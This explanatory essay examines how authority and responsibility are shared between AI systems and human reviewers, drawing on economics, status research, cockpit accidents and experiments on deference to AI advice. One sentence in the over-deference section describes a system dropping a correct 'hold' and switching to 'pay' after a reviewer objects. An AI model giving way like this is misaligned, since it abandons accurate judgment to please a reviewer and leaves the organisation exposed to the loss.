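# Deference and authority when AI systems and human reviewers share responsibility for decisions

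## What does it mean for an AI system and a reviewer to share a decision?

Organisations now divide many decisions between an AI system, which recommends or acts, and a human reviewer, who checks, approves or overrules it. Banks do this with loan applications, hospitals with scans and restaurant chains with shift rotas. The two parties rarely have equal authority, and the one with the right to decide often lacks the information the decision depends on. Economists, sociologists, engineers and lawyers all study these arrangements, but they do not always mean the same thing by "authority" or "responsibility".

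Suppose a company receives a hundred invoices a day. An AI system reads the whole file on each one (the purchase order, the delivery record, the supplier's bank details and its past invoices) and recommends "pay" or "hold". A manager then approves or overrules the recommendation. Her screen shows the supplier's name, the amount, the recommendation and a one-line reason. She can open the rest of the file, but reading it takes ten minutes, so reading all hundred would take almost seventeen hours. She also knows a few things that aren't in any file, such as that a supplier called yesterday to admit billing twice. If the company pays a forged invoice, it loses the money. If it holds a genuine one, the supplier waits and may charge a late fee.

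### Four ways to divide the work

In the example as it stands, the system advises and the person decides. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, calls this the assistant role. The clinicians in the study worked this way, and weighing the system's output and sometimes rejecting it was an ordinary part of their job.

A system's advice can become harder to reject without any change in the software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine a system that recommends how to allocate work. In one office, staff can question the recommendation and a human manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the same recommendation is the default, and anyone who departs from it must justify doing so. Suppose the company asked its invoice manager for a written explanation each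 time she overruled the system but not when she agreed with it. She would have the same right to decide, but overruling the system would take more work.

A second arrangement lets the system act unless someone stops it. The system pays the invoice at once, and the manager may recall the payment afterwards. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a theoretical economics paper, calls this contingent delegation and points out that the value of the power to intervene depends on the cost of reversal. If recalling a payment costs 200 euros in bank charges and staff time, a manager will do it only when the error would lose more than that, so she will let a 150-euro error stand.

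In the third arrangement, the system decides and the person explains the decision to others. Lee and Mutlu's group found this among bank staff, who had to tell customers why automated underwriting had refused them a loan. In the invoice office, a supplier would call to ask where its money was, and the manager could not release the payment or see why the system had held it.

The fourth reverses the order. The manager decides first, and the system compares her decision with the file and flags any conflict. Depending on the rights that come with it, the flag may be a warning that the manager can dismiss with a click or a block that only a second person can lift. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that authority always attaches to a particular action, such as proposing, executing, approving, stopping or escalating. They note that a critic can find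 a fault without having the right to halt the work.

One company can use all of these arrangements at the same time. It might let the system pay small bills on its own, ask the manager to approve large ones, and have the system check whatever she enters by hand.

### Status, formal authority and real authority

Status is rank based on respect and presumed competence, and it may or may not come with a right to decide. Expectation states theory describes how members of human groups infer competence from visible characteristics and give more influence to those who seem competent. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that labels such as "assistant", "adviser" and "manager" may position the same technology differently. Renaming the invoice system "Senior Payments Auditor" might raise its status but would not give it the right to pay bills.

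Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision. Whoever holds it over disagreements between the system and the reviewer has the final say. Real authority is effective control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole drew this distinction, and their model shows how one party can hold formal authority while another has real authority.

The model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who investigates the options and proposes one. Each of them learns what the options are worth only with some probability, *E* for the principal and *e* for the agent. A principal who has the facts picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed. A principal who lacks them approves the proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

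*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her best option, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find out.

Suppose the invoice manager opens ten files out of a hundred (*E* = 0.1), the system always reaches a view (*e* = 1), and its answers bring the company 90 per cent of the value that the best answers would (*α* = 0.9). Her own judgment then settles ten invoices, and the system's recommendations settle the other ninety. Although her name is on all hundred approvals and she has formal authority over every payment, the system has real authority over ninety of them.

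The same model explains why she opens so few files. Her gain from being better informed is proportional to (1 − *eα*)·*B*, which here is a tenth of *B*. If *α* were only 0.5, it would be half of *B*. She therefore has less reason to open files when the system is better, and as she opens fewer, more real authority passes to the system. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the factors that move real authority down a hierarchy. The manager faces both, because she has more files than she can read and her suppliers expect payment by a set date.

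Only part of Aghion and Tirole's model applies to software. Their agent is a person with his own interests, who works harder to find good projects when his superior is less likely to overrule him. An invoice system reads every file whatever the manager does, so the part of the theory about initiative has no obvious counterpart. The part about information does apply, as does the concern that the agent's aims may differ from the superior's, although with an AI system the difference may come from outside the company.

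Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, makes this last point about commercial language models. The vendor fixes a model's values in training, the organisation that buys access configures prompts and workflows, and the individual user asks questions and applies judgment. The buyer can shift the model's recommendations only within limits the vendor has set. Park adds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off. Because the invoice system offers only "pay" and "hold", a manager using it is unlikely to think of paying the undisputed half and querying the rest.

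Zheng and colleagues turn the distinction into a test of whether an approval is substantive. The approver must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override or escalate. By that test, the manager's approval is substantive for the ten invoices she opens but close to a formality for most of the rest.

### Over-deference and under-deference

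Deference is giving up one's own judgment for another's because of who or what the other is. It can go wrong in two ways.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Correct acceptance: the system recommends "pay" on a genuine invoice and the manager approves | Under-deference: the manager holds the genuine invoice and the supplier goes unpaid |
| **System is wrong** | Over-deference: the system recommends "pay" on a forged invoice and the manager approves | Correct overruling: the manager holds the forged invoice and saves the money |

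The table groups cases by outcome, regardless of the reviewer's motives. A manager who reads the file, believes the invoice is forged and still clicks "approve" because the system must know better has fully deferred. A manager who approves it without opening the file had no judgment to give up, but both cases belong in the same cell. The remedies differ because the first manager needs confidence in their own judgment and the second needs time to read the file.

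Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to automated systems, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. The system can also defer to the person, as when the manager objects to a correct "hold" and the system changes its recommendation to "pay". The same table then applies with the parties swapped.

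A reviewer cannot avoid both errors just by accepting more or fewer of the system's answers. Suppose the system is right on 90 of the day's hundred invoices. A manager who accepts every answer makes ten errors, all of them over-deference. On average, a manager who overrules twenty answers at random corrects two errors but reverses eighteen correct answers, leaving 26 errors in total. If both kinds of error do equal harm, overruling helps only where the system is more likely to be wrong than right. In practice, the harms are seldom equal. If paying a forged invoice does twenty times the damage of holding a genuine one, the manager should overrule a "pay" whenever she puts the chance of forgery above one in 21.

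### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the system recommends "pay" on a forged invoice, the manager approves, and the company loses 40,000 euros. Asking who was responsible combines several questions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four senses of the word, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), expresses roughly the same four senses as questions: whose duty was it to act, what caused the loss, who is answerable for it, and who is liable for it?

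A person with role responsibility must answer for the duties attached to their position. The manager's job includes checking payments, so she has role responsibility for the forged invoice whether or not she looked at it. Porter and colleagues add criteria for whether it is reasonable to impose such a duty. The organisation should state the duty clearly and fit it to the context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. An instruction to check every invoice thoroughly and also clear the queue by five o'clock fails the last two criteria.

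Causal responsibility is how much a party's action contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues ask only whether the party was a cause at all. They count it as one if its action was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. The forger's letter, the system's output of "pay" and the manager's approval were together sufficient for the loss, and no two of them would have been, so all three are causes. Other researchers have tried to measure how large each share was, which is harder.

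Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues argue that the system cannot be responsible in this sense because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because they think AI systems lack consciousness, understanding, or reasons of their own. On this view, a system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties, and any blame for the forged invoice must fall on people or institutions: the manager, whoever set her workload, the company, or the vendor.

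Liability is the legal duty to bear the penalty or pay for the harm, and it need not follow blame. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a condition of both liability and moral responsibility, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. The standard case is an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence. The manager could therefore be mostly to blame for the loss of 40,000 euros while her company pays all of it.

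### When responsibility outruns authority

In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) offer a four-part scheme for judging whether a division of work between person and machine is sound. They developed it for partly automated cars. Ability is having the means to do the task, including skill, time and tools. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do. Control is steering events towards the result the actor wants. Responsibility is what an organisation assigns to the actor beforehand and what others hold the actor to afterwards. Their "authority" is close to formal authority, and their "control" is close to real authority.

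Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives the actor a reason to exercise it. Flemisch and colleagues say that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. They add that whoever had more control should carry more responsibility, which for a machine falls to the people and organisations behind it.

The invoice manager has authority over all hundred payments she answers for, so the first limit holds. She has time to judge only ten of them, so the second does not. A company following the scheme could increase her ability by shortening the queue or making the files quicker to read. It could instead reduce her authority and responsibility by having her approve, and answer for, only the invoices above a certain sum.

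Designers sometimes knowingly accept a misfit. In an experimental car that Flemisch and colleagues describe, the driver could always override the automation, even in an emergency too sudden for any human to handle, because the law at the time required it. A failure can also be unintended, when the reviewer is wrong about what the system does and its designers are wrong about what the reviewer does. If the manager assumes that the system compares bank details with earlier invoices, and the designers assumed that she would do it, nobody compares them.

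People are in a responsibility-authority double bind when they must answer for an outcome but don't have enough authority to affect it. The term comes from research on accidents in hospitals, cockpits and power stations. *Behind Human Error* (Woods et al., 1994) describes a nuclear plant whose management demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were equally at fault for breaking a procedure and for following one that turned out to be inadequate.

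A machine adviser can put a person in the same bind even if the person keeps formal authority, because it takes over the problem-solving and leaves the person to answer for the result. Woods and colleagues describe three ways the person can turn out to have been wrong. In the invoice office, the manager can overrule a correct "pay" or approve an incorrect one. She can also correctly suspect a forgery but mishandle it, for example by ringing the telephone number printed on the forged invoice to check it. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, a study of anaesthetists at work, Cook and Woods (1994) ask how much evidence of a machine error would justify setting the machine's answer aside. The manager has to decide this for each invoice before she knows which ones are forged, and her employer reviews her decision after that is known.

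The problem is worse when the system makes the decision and the person only explains it. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry. The bank staff they interviewed sometimes believed that a refusal had ignored a customer's circumstances, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster. The staff had few ways to record this concern or change the result, but they still had to give the customer a reason.

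## What do human teams show about status and deference?

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied who defers to whom in groups where one member has the rank and another has the information. Sociologists mostly studied strangers in laboratories and asked how a visible mark of status gives a person influence. Accident investigators and aviation psychologists asked why a junior crew member who sees a danger may fail to get the captain to act on it.

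### From a job title to influence

*Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch; Stanford report 1971, journal article 1972) reviews more than a dozen studies that found people's status outside a group largely determined their influence inside it. During ward rounds at a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor participated more than the most assertive nurse. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots influenced group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. Pilots kept this advantage when they were wrong, and even when the crew's task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture.

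These sociologists proposed expectation states theory as an explanation. Suppose a surgeon and a porter sit on a hospital committee that has to choose new wheelchairs. According to the theory, their job titles affect their influence on the committee in four steps.

1. The two differ in occupation, which people around them rank, so the difference becomes a cue that both of them use.
2. Neither asks whether surgical training has any bearing on wheelchairs. People treat a status difference as relevant to the task unless something shows that it isn't. Berger's group named this the burden of proof process, because the burden falls on whoever wants to set status aside.
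3. Both then expect the surgeon to be better at choosing wheelchairs.
4. The committee asks the surgeon for opinions more often, and the surgeon offers more of them, gets a warmer response and gives way less in a disagreement.

This can happen without the surgeon or the porter being aware of it. The expectation also tends to confirm itself, because members who talk more and meet more agreement look more competent. *Status in Experimentally Produced Groups* (Sherif, White and Harvey, 1955) reports an experiment with two small groups in which members' estimates of each member's performance followed that member's standing in the group.

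*Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980), a review of roughly the first decade of this research, mentions a study in which experimenters gave the leaders of three-person groups facts that the followers did not have. Group members asked male leaders for those facts more often than they asked female leaders. A person can therefore hold the relevant information but have little real authority if others don't ask for it.

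People take more than status into account. If the porter mentions pushing wheelchairs for twenty years, the theory predicts that the committee will combine this with the difference in occupation, and that the surgeon's advantage will shrink. Most of the experiments in the 1980 review support the idea that people combine information this way, although one found that participants ignored a difference in age when they already knew about each other's abilities. Status also has less effect when people already know each other. The theory applies only to groups that share a task, have some idea of what counts as success or failure, and feel jointly responsible for the result.

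### Measuring who gives way

To test the theory, Berger and his co-workers needed a setting that isolated the effect of status. They seated two participants out of each other's sight and showed them large rectangles made up of small black and white ones. Each participant judged which colour covered more area, saw the partner's answer as a light on a console, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters told participants that every picture had a correct answer and that the skill involved, "contrast sensitivity", was unrelated to artistic or mathematical ability, but they had chosen pictures that people call white about half the time. They also controlled the lights, so they could decide when the partners would appear to disagree.

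The measure is the probability that a participant stays with the first answer after a disagreement, written P(s). A lower value means more deference.

The best-known version tested 180 US Air Force staff sergeants. The experimenters told some that their partner was an airman third class, who ranked below them, and others that he was a captain, who ranked above them. They also said the partner came from a distant unit, so that the men wouldn't think he was in their own chain of command. The experimenters gave some of the men further information, with the following results.

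| What the sergeant learned about his partner | P(s) with an "airman" | P(s) with a "captain" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Rank, and a general test score that matched it | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rank, score, and a claim that the score predicts skill at the task | 0.88 | 0.74 |

With rank alone, the gap was two decisions per man out of about 38 disagreements. Individual sergeants differed from one another by more than that, and a gap of this size among 65 men could be due to chance. Across all 180 men, sergeants kept an average of 31.7 answers when disagreeing with an airman and 28.2 when disagreeing with a captain, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Even so, a sergeant who thought he was disagreeing with a captain kept his own answer about three times in four.

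Later researchers put the relationship into a formula:

P(s) = *m* + *q*(*e*_self − *e*_other)

Here *m* is the baseline tendency to reject influence, the value of P(s) when neither partner has an advantage. The term *e*_self is how well the participant expects to do at the task, and *e*_other is how well the participant expects the partner to do. Their difference is the expectation advantage, which is positive for the higher-status partner and negative for the lower-status one. The factor *q* is how strongly that advantage affects behaviour.

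The standard version of the theory, which Berger and others published in 1977, derives the expectations from the chains of association that link a person's status to success at the task. A longer chain has a weaker effect. Rank with no stated connection to the task acts through a chain of four links, with a strength of 0.1358, and another of five links, with a strength of 0.0542. The second chain adds less than its full strength because the first has already done part of the work:

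*e* = 1 − (1 − 0.1358)(1 − 0.0542) = 0.183

A sergeant paired with an airman therefore has *e*_self = 0.183 and *e*_other = −0.183, an advantage of about 0.365. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, a meta-analysis of 28 such experiments (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009), gives *m* = 0.7894 and *q* = 0.0602 for the Air Force study. The formula then yields 0.7894 + 0.0602 × 0.365 = 0.81 with an airman and 0.7894 − 0.0602 × 0.365 = 0.77 with a captain. The observed values were 0.81 and 0.75. The predictions fit fairly well, but this is a weak test because *m* and *q* come from the same data.

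The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. Thye and Kalkhoff list values of *q* from 0.005 to 0.22. The same difference in rank would change P(s) by about 16 percentage points in the experiment with the highest value and by less than half a point in the one with the lowest. Procedure accounts for some of this variation. In a computerised version of the experiment, participants deferred more often overall (*m* was lower by about 0.13), but status made less difference to them (*q* was lower by about 0.05). Only four experiments used that version, all from 1996 or later, so the computer may not have caused these differences. Thye and Kalkhoff also found substantial variation that procedure, sample size, number of trials and the share of excluded participants could not explain. The direction of the status effect is well supported, but no particular estimate from these experiments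 can be assumed to apply in a workplace.

The experiment also can't show whether deference did any harm, because the pictures had no clear right answer. But deference can do harm when the junior partner is better informed. Suppose two partners disagree on a hundred yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time, and the junior partner is right on 60. If the senior partner prevails 75 times, regardless of who is right, the pair gets only 45 right. They would get 50 by tossing a coin and 60 by always following the junior partner.

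### Captains and their crews

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew noticed a problem with the landing gear. The captain put the aircraft into a holding pattern and worked on the problem for about an hour. The first officer and the flight engineer made several remarks about the falling fuel level, but the captain did not act on them. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six miles short of the runway, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

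The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the crash faulted the captain for not monitoring the fuel and not responding to his crew's remarks. It also faulted the other two men for either failing to grasp how serious the shortage was or failing to get their concern across. A steep authority gradient can explain why a junior officer who knows that the fuel is nearly gone says so too softly, but not why he might have misjudged the fuel himself.

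Twenty-one months earlier, two Boeing 747s had collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the Dutch airline KLM's aircraft had begun his take-off run without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the Pan American aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was and carried on. In both cockpits, the junior man had voiced the decisive information, or at least the decisive doubt, but the captain had the final say and could decide without checking.

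The wording of such remarks matters. Linguists call it mitigated speech when a speaker softens a message out of deference or politeness. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, distinguished degrees of mitigation in what pilots say to each other. Applied to a fuel shortage, the range runs roughly as follows:

- a command: "Turn towards the airport now."
- a statement of joint obligation: "We need to land."
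- a suggestion: "Why don't we land?"
- a question: "Do you think we should land?"
- a preference: "Perhaps we should think about landing soon."
- a hint: "I wonder how long the fuel will last."

All six could come from an officer with the same belief about the fuel. The hint gets the speaker into the least trouble if the captain takes offence, but the captain has to work out that there is a problem and that he should act. A captain who is busy with the landing gear and expects little from a junior colleague's remarks may not realise either.

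### What crew resource management teaches, and how well it works

After the Portland crash, the Safety Board recommended that the US aviation regulator's inspectors urge airlines to train crews in flight deck management. The Board wanted captains to learn participative management and other crew members to learn assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on how to teach this, and in 1981 United became the first US airline with a comprehensive programme. The training became known as crew resource management and was standard around the world by the 1990s.

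The training leaves the captain in command but teaches captains to brief their crews, ask for information and explain their plans. It teaches junior members to state a position and hold to it until the facts convince them another option is better. Programmes also cover workload, situational awareness and sharing information, and recent ones assume that people will make errors and that a crew should catch them. Hospitals have borrowed parts of the approach. When a doctor inserts a catheter into a large vein, for example, a lower-ranking observer may follow a checklist and speak up if the doctor breaks sterile procedure.

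Pilots have credited crew resource management training with saving lives. In 1989 United Flight 232 lost its hydraulic controls, but the crew brought it down at Sioux City, Iowa, and many of those aboard survived. The captain, Al Haynes, said that nobody on the flight deck had practised for such a failure and that they would not have made it without everyone's contribution. In 2011, by contrast, First Air Flight 6560 drifted off course and crashed near Resolute in northern Canada after the captain dismissed several warnings from the first officer. Canadian investigators pointed to poor crew resource management and to the lack of a standard phrase or procedure for raising such a problem.

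*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. One reason is that serious accidents are rare. If an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and expects one serious accident in every two million, it will wait four years for an accident on average, and a programme that halved the risk would take decades to show up in its record. Navigation equipment and cockpit warnings were also improving over the same period, and soon few airlines without the training were left for comparison.

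*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to two groups, one of which attended a workshop on how and why to speak up before taking part in a simulated operation. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave participants in both groups a reason to object. The study found no statistically significant difference in speaking up between the groups. The workshop was one short session, unlike the recurrent training that airlines give, and a sample of 71 could miss a modest benefit. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people stay silent mainly because nobody has taught them what to say.

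### The argument over national culture

Some writers attribute silence in the cockpit to the crew's nationality. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on "power distance", which is roughly how far people accept unequal power and how reluctant subordinates are to disagree with superiors. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularized the use of this idea to explain plane crashes. One of its main examples is Korean Air Flight 801, which flew into a hill on approach to Guam in 1997 after the junior crew members failed to correct the captain in time.

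Some evidence supports the idea. Merritt (2000), in *Culture in the Cockpit*, surveyed more than 9,400 airline pilots in 19 countries and found that national differences in their attitudes to authority resembled those Hofstede had reported for other workers. Questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence about accidents, though. Countries with high power distance also tend to be poorer, and airlines and airports with less money may be less safe for reasons unrelated to deference.

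The accidents fit the theory badly. American, Dutch and Canadian captains disregarded their juniors at Portland, Tenerife and Resolute, even though all three countries score fairly low on power distance. In the Guam crash, the US Safety Board blamed the captain's conduct of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training and the US authorities' restriction of a ground-based altitude warning as contributing causes. Korean Air later reformed its training, and its safety record improved within a few years. That improvement is as consistent with the Board's simpler view that the training had been poor as with Gladwell's view that a crew can overcome a cultural legacy.

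National culture may well make an authority gradient steeper or shallower. But it adds little to the explanation of a particular crash unless the investigator can show that a crew of another nationality, with the same ranks, training and fatigue, would have behaved differently.

### Does hierarchy help or hurt teams?

These accidents are a biased sample, since nobody investigates the flights on which a junior officer rightly deferred to an experienced captain. The usual case for hierarchy is that clear ranks help people coordinate and the prospect of promotion gives them a reason to work. Barkett (2026) summarises this case in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a thesis that repeats Berger's experiment with AI systems.

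*Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (Greer and colleagues, 2018) examines how hierarchy relates to team performance across 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. On average, more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse, with a corrected correlation of −0.08. The correlation with viability, a team's capacity to keep working together, was −0.11. A correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than one per cent of the differences in performance, so knowing how hierarchical a team is barely helps predict how well it will do.

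Greer's group found that hierarchy harmed teams by creating conflict over rank and resources. The harm was greater when membership kept changing, members had different skills, or ranks could shift. The group did not find the expected benefit from better coordination, although hierarchy did help more when the task was ambiguous. Many of the underlying studies observed existing teams rather than assigning ranks at random, so some teams may have become more hierarchical because they were already in trouble.

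The finding about different skills fits the cases above because, in a team of specialists, the most knowledgeable member changes from one question to the next, while formal rank usually stays the same.

### Which of these effects need a human partner?

The anaesthetists in the Raemer study named several obstacles to speaking up, including uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes about colleagues, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Uncertainty and respect for experience could also arise between a person and a machine because, unlike fear of repercussions, they don't require someone who can punish and someone who can suffer for it.

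People can form expectations of competence about a partner that is not a person. The Air Force sergeants deferred to a captain who did not exist, and a control machine produced every disagreement. They had no reason to fear him or seek his approval, but they believed he was an officer, and a military rank has a settled meaning that a label on software may lack. The experiment makes it plausible that a title could raise a reviewer's deference to an AI system, but it can't show that one does.

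The invoice system has no job to lose, so it would not withhold a warning out of fear, as a first officer might. The manager who reviews its output does have a job to lose, and she may keep a well-founded doubt to herself if her employer questions her whenever she overrules the system and never when she agrees with it. She would be afraid of her employer rather than the system.

People may hedge to avoid giving offence, but their reason for hedging doesn't change its effect on the listener. The manager can easily overlook an on-screen message that "some details may merit review", even if the detail is a new bank account in another country. Designers can fix this more easily than airlines can, because they can rewrite the message once for every user, whereas an airline has to train each first officer.

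Greer and colleagues blame much of the harm on a contest for rank, which requires members who want esteem. An invoice system does not want esteem, but the department that bought it and the clerks whose work it took over might, and they could still fight over how much weight its recommendations should carry.

Crew resource management divides the same way. Its advice to captains, to ask for information and take objections seriously, applies to human reviewers with little change. Designers set the system's assertiveness by deciding how plainly a warning states the danger, whether it repeats after the reviewer dismisses it, and whether it can block the action. Even when a warning is forceful, people may still not know which instruction to obey if another authority contradicts it, as happened before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002.

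## When do reviewers accept a system's wrong answer or reject its right one?

Experiments with physicians, teachers and members of the public show that reviewers accept many of an AI system's wrong answers, even though the system cannot punish them for disagreeing the way a captain might punish a first officer. Reviewers also reject many of its right answers, and the same group can do both.

### Physicians and a failing system

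*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary, summarises a randomised study of what physicians do when a system they are using starts to fail, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, to 50 and finally to zero. In the last block of cases they also mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when asked directly.

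If the physicians' 81 per cent score belongs to the first block, as the summary suggests, it was lower than the 90 per cent they would have scored by accepting all the system's answers. In at least nine cases out of a hundred, then, the system was right and the physician was wrong. In the last block the system was always wrong, so physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly, which they did 58 per cent of the time. The other 42 per cent may include their own mistakes as well as wrong answers they accepted from the system.

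The physicians therefore rejected more than half of the system's answers in the last block, yet most of them did not report that the system had deteriorated. Apparently a reviewer can judge a single case well enough to overrule the system without concluding anything about the next case. An invoice manager who catches four forgeries in one morning might treat each as a one-off and keep approving the rest at her usual speed. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

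The heart-sound study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Systems in use rarely go from 90 per cent reliability to zero, so we should not expect a 23-point drop in an ordinary clinic, but a slower decline in reliability would probably be harder to notice. Neely doubts that a credit officer or junior lawyer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

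### Recommendations that tip a close choice

Many decisions have no clearly right answer, and a recommendation can settle them without anyone making an obvious mistake. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the United States, recruited online to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The system never recommended the fifth candidate, who was unqualified. A participant who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to take two from one group and one from the other.

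The "AI system" was a simulation whose racial preference the researchers controlled. They copied the average preference of three real language models for the milder bias towards White candidates in high-paying jobs, and reversed it to create the opposite bias. The results for those jobs follow.

| Recommendations | How often the system favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
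| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Mild bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Mild bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the system's preference almost exactly when its bias was mild, and softened it slightly when the bias was total. A low opinion of the system only partly protected them from its influence. Among participants who called its recommendations poor, the probability of favouring White candidates still fell by about 45 percentage points when the system recommended only non-White ones.

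The researchers had matched the qualified candidates, so when two were equally good and one place was left, the system's recommendation was as reasonable a tie-breaker as any other. The harm comes from the pattern across many decisions, which is hard to detect in the four rounds each participant saw. The experiment is good evidence that human review won't filter a bias out of close calls, but weaker evidence that people would accept a plainly worse candidate, and the analysis excluded every trial in which a participant picked the unqualified one. The participants were members of the public rather than a sample of recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not choose noticeably differently.

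Before screening any résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices were less stereotypical, by about 13 points in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

### Errors in plain view

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a Greek experiment in which 1,339 teachers each saw one piece of student work, a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The list implied a fair mark of 8 for some teachers, making the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The experimenters told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

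The outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points away. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought an AI system had given it ended up about 1.6 points away. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline figure, a 22 per cent larger distance under the AI label, is based on this difference.

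When the mark was too lenient, the distances were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI system, and the difference was not significant. Its confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks could have gone undetected. However, a joint analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou said the findings challenged the assumption that human oversight is enough to prevent AI mistakes. The results for teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's marking support her point at least as well as the comparison between the AI and colleague labels. These teachers left almost half of a three-point error in place, even though the answers were ticked and crossed beside it. The remaining error was somewhat larger when the marking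 was attributed to AI. Each teacher marked only one imaginary exercise, for a fifty-cent donation to charity, so some may not have looked closely.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to perceived ability, saying that teachers let a harsh mark stand when they thought the AI grader was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. The researchers also asked about ability after the teachers had chosen their marks, and they describe this evidence as suggestive. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. Like the people who screened résumés, they could be sceptical of a system and still follow it.

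An older study, *Do as AI say* (2021), found no such effect of the label. Physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or from another person. Seeing the advice seems to matter more than who gave it.

### Rejecting the better answer

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study that allows a direct comparison of the two errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of the product's ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

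| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The better-known result, in the right-hand column, shows severe over-deference. But readers in every group also gave wrong ratings on about a fifth of the mammograms for which the system suggested the correct one. Experience hardly changed that figure, though experienced readers were more than twice as likely to resist a wrong suggestion. The system was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a clinical product, so the percentages apply to this test rather than to radiologists' performance in general.

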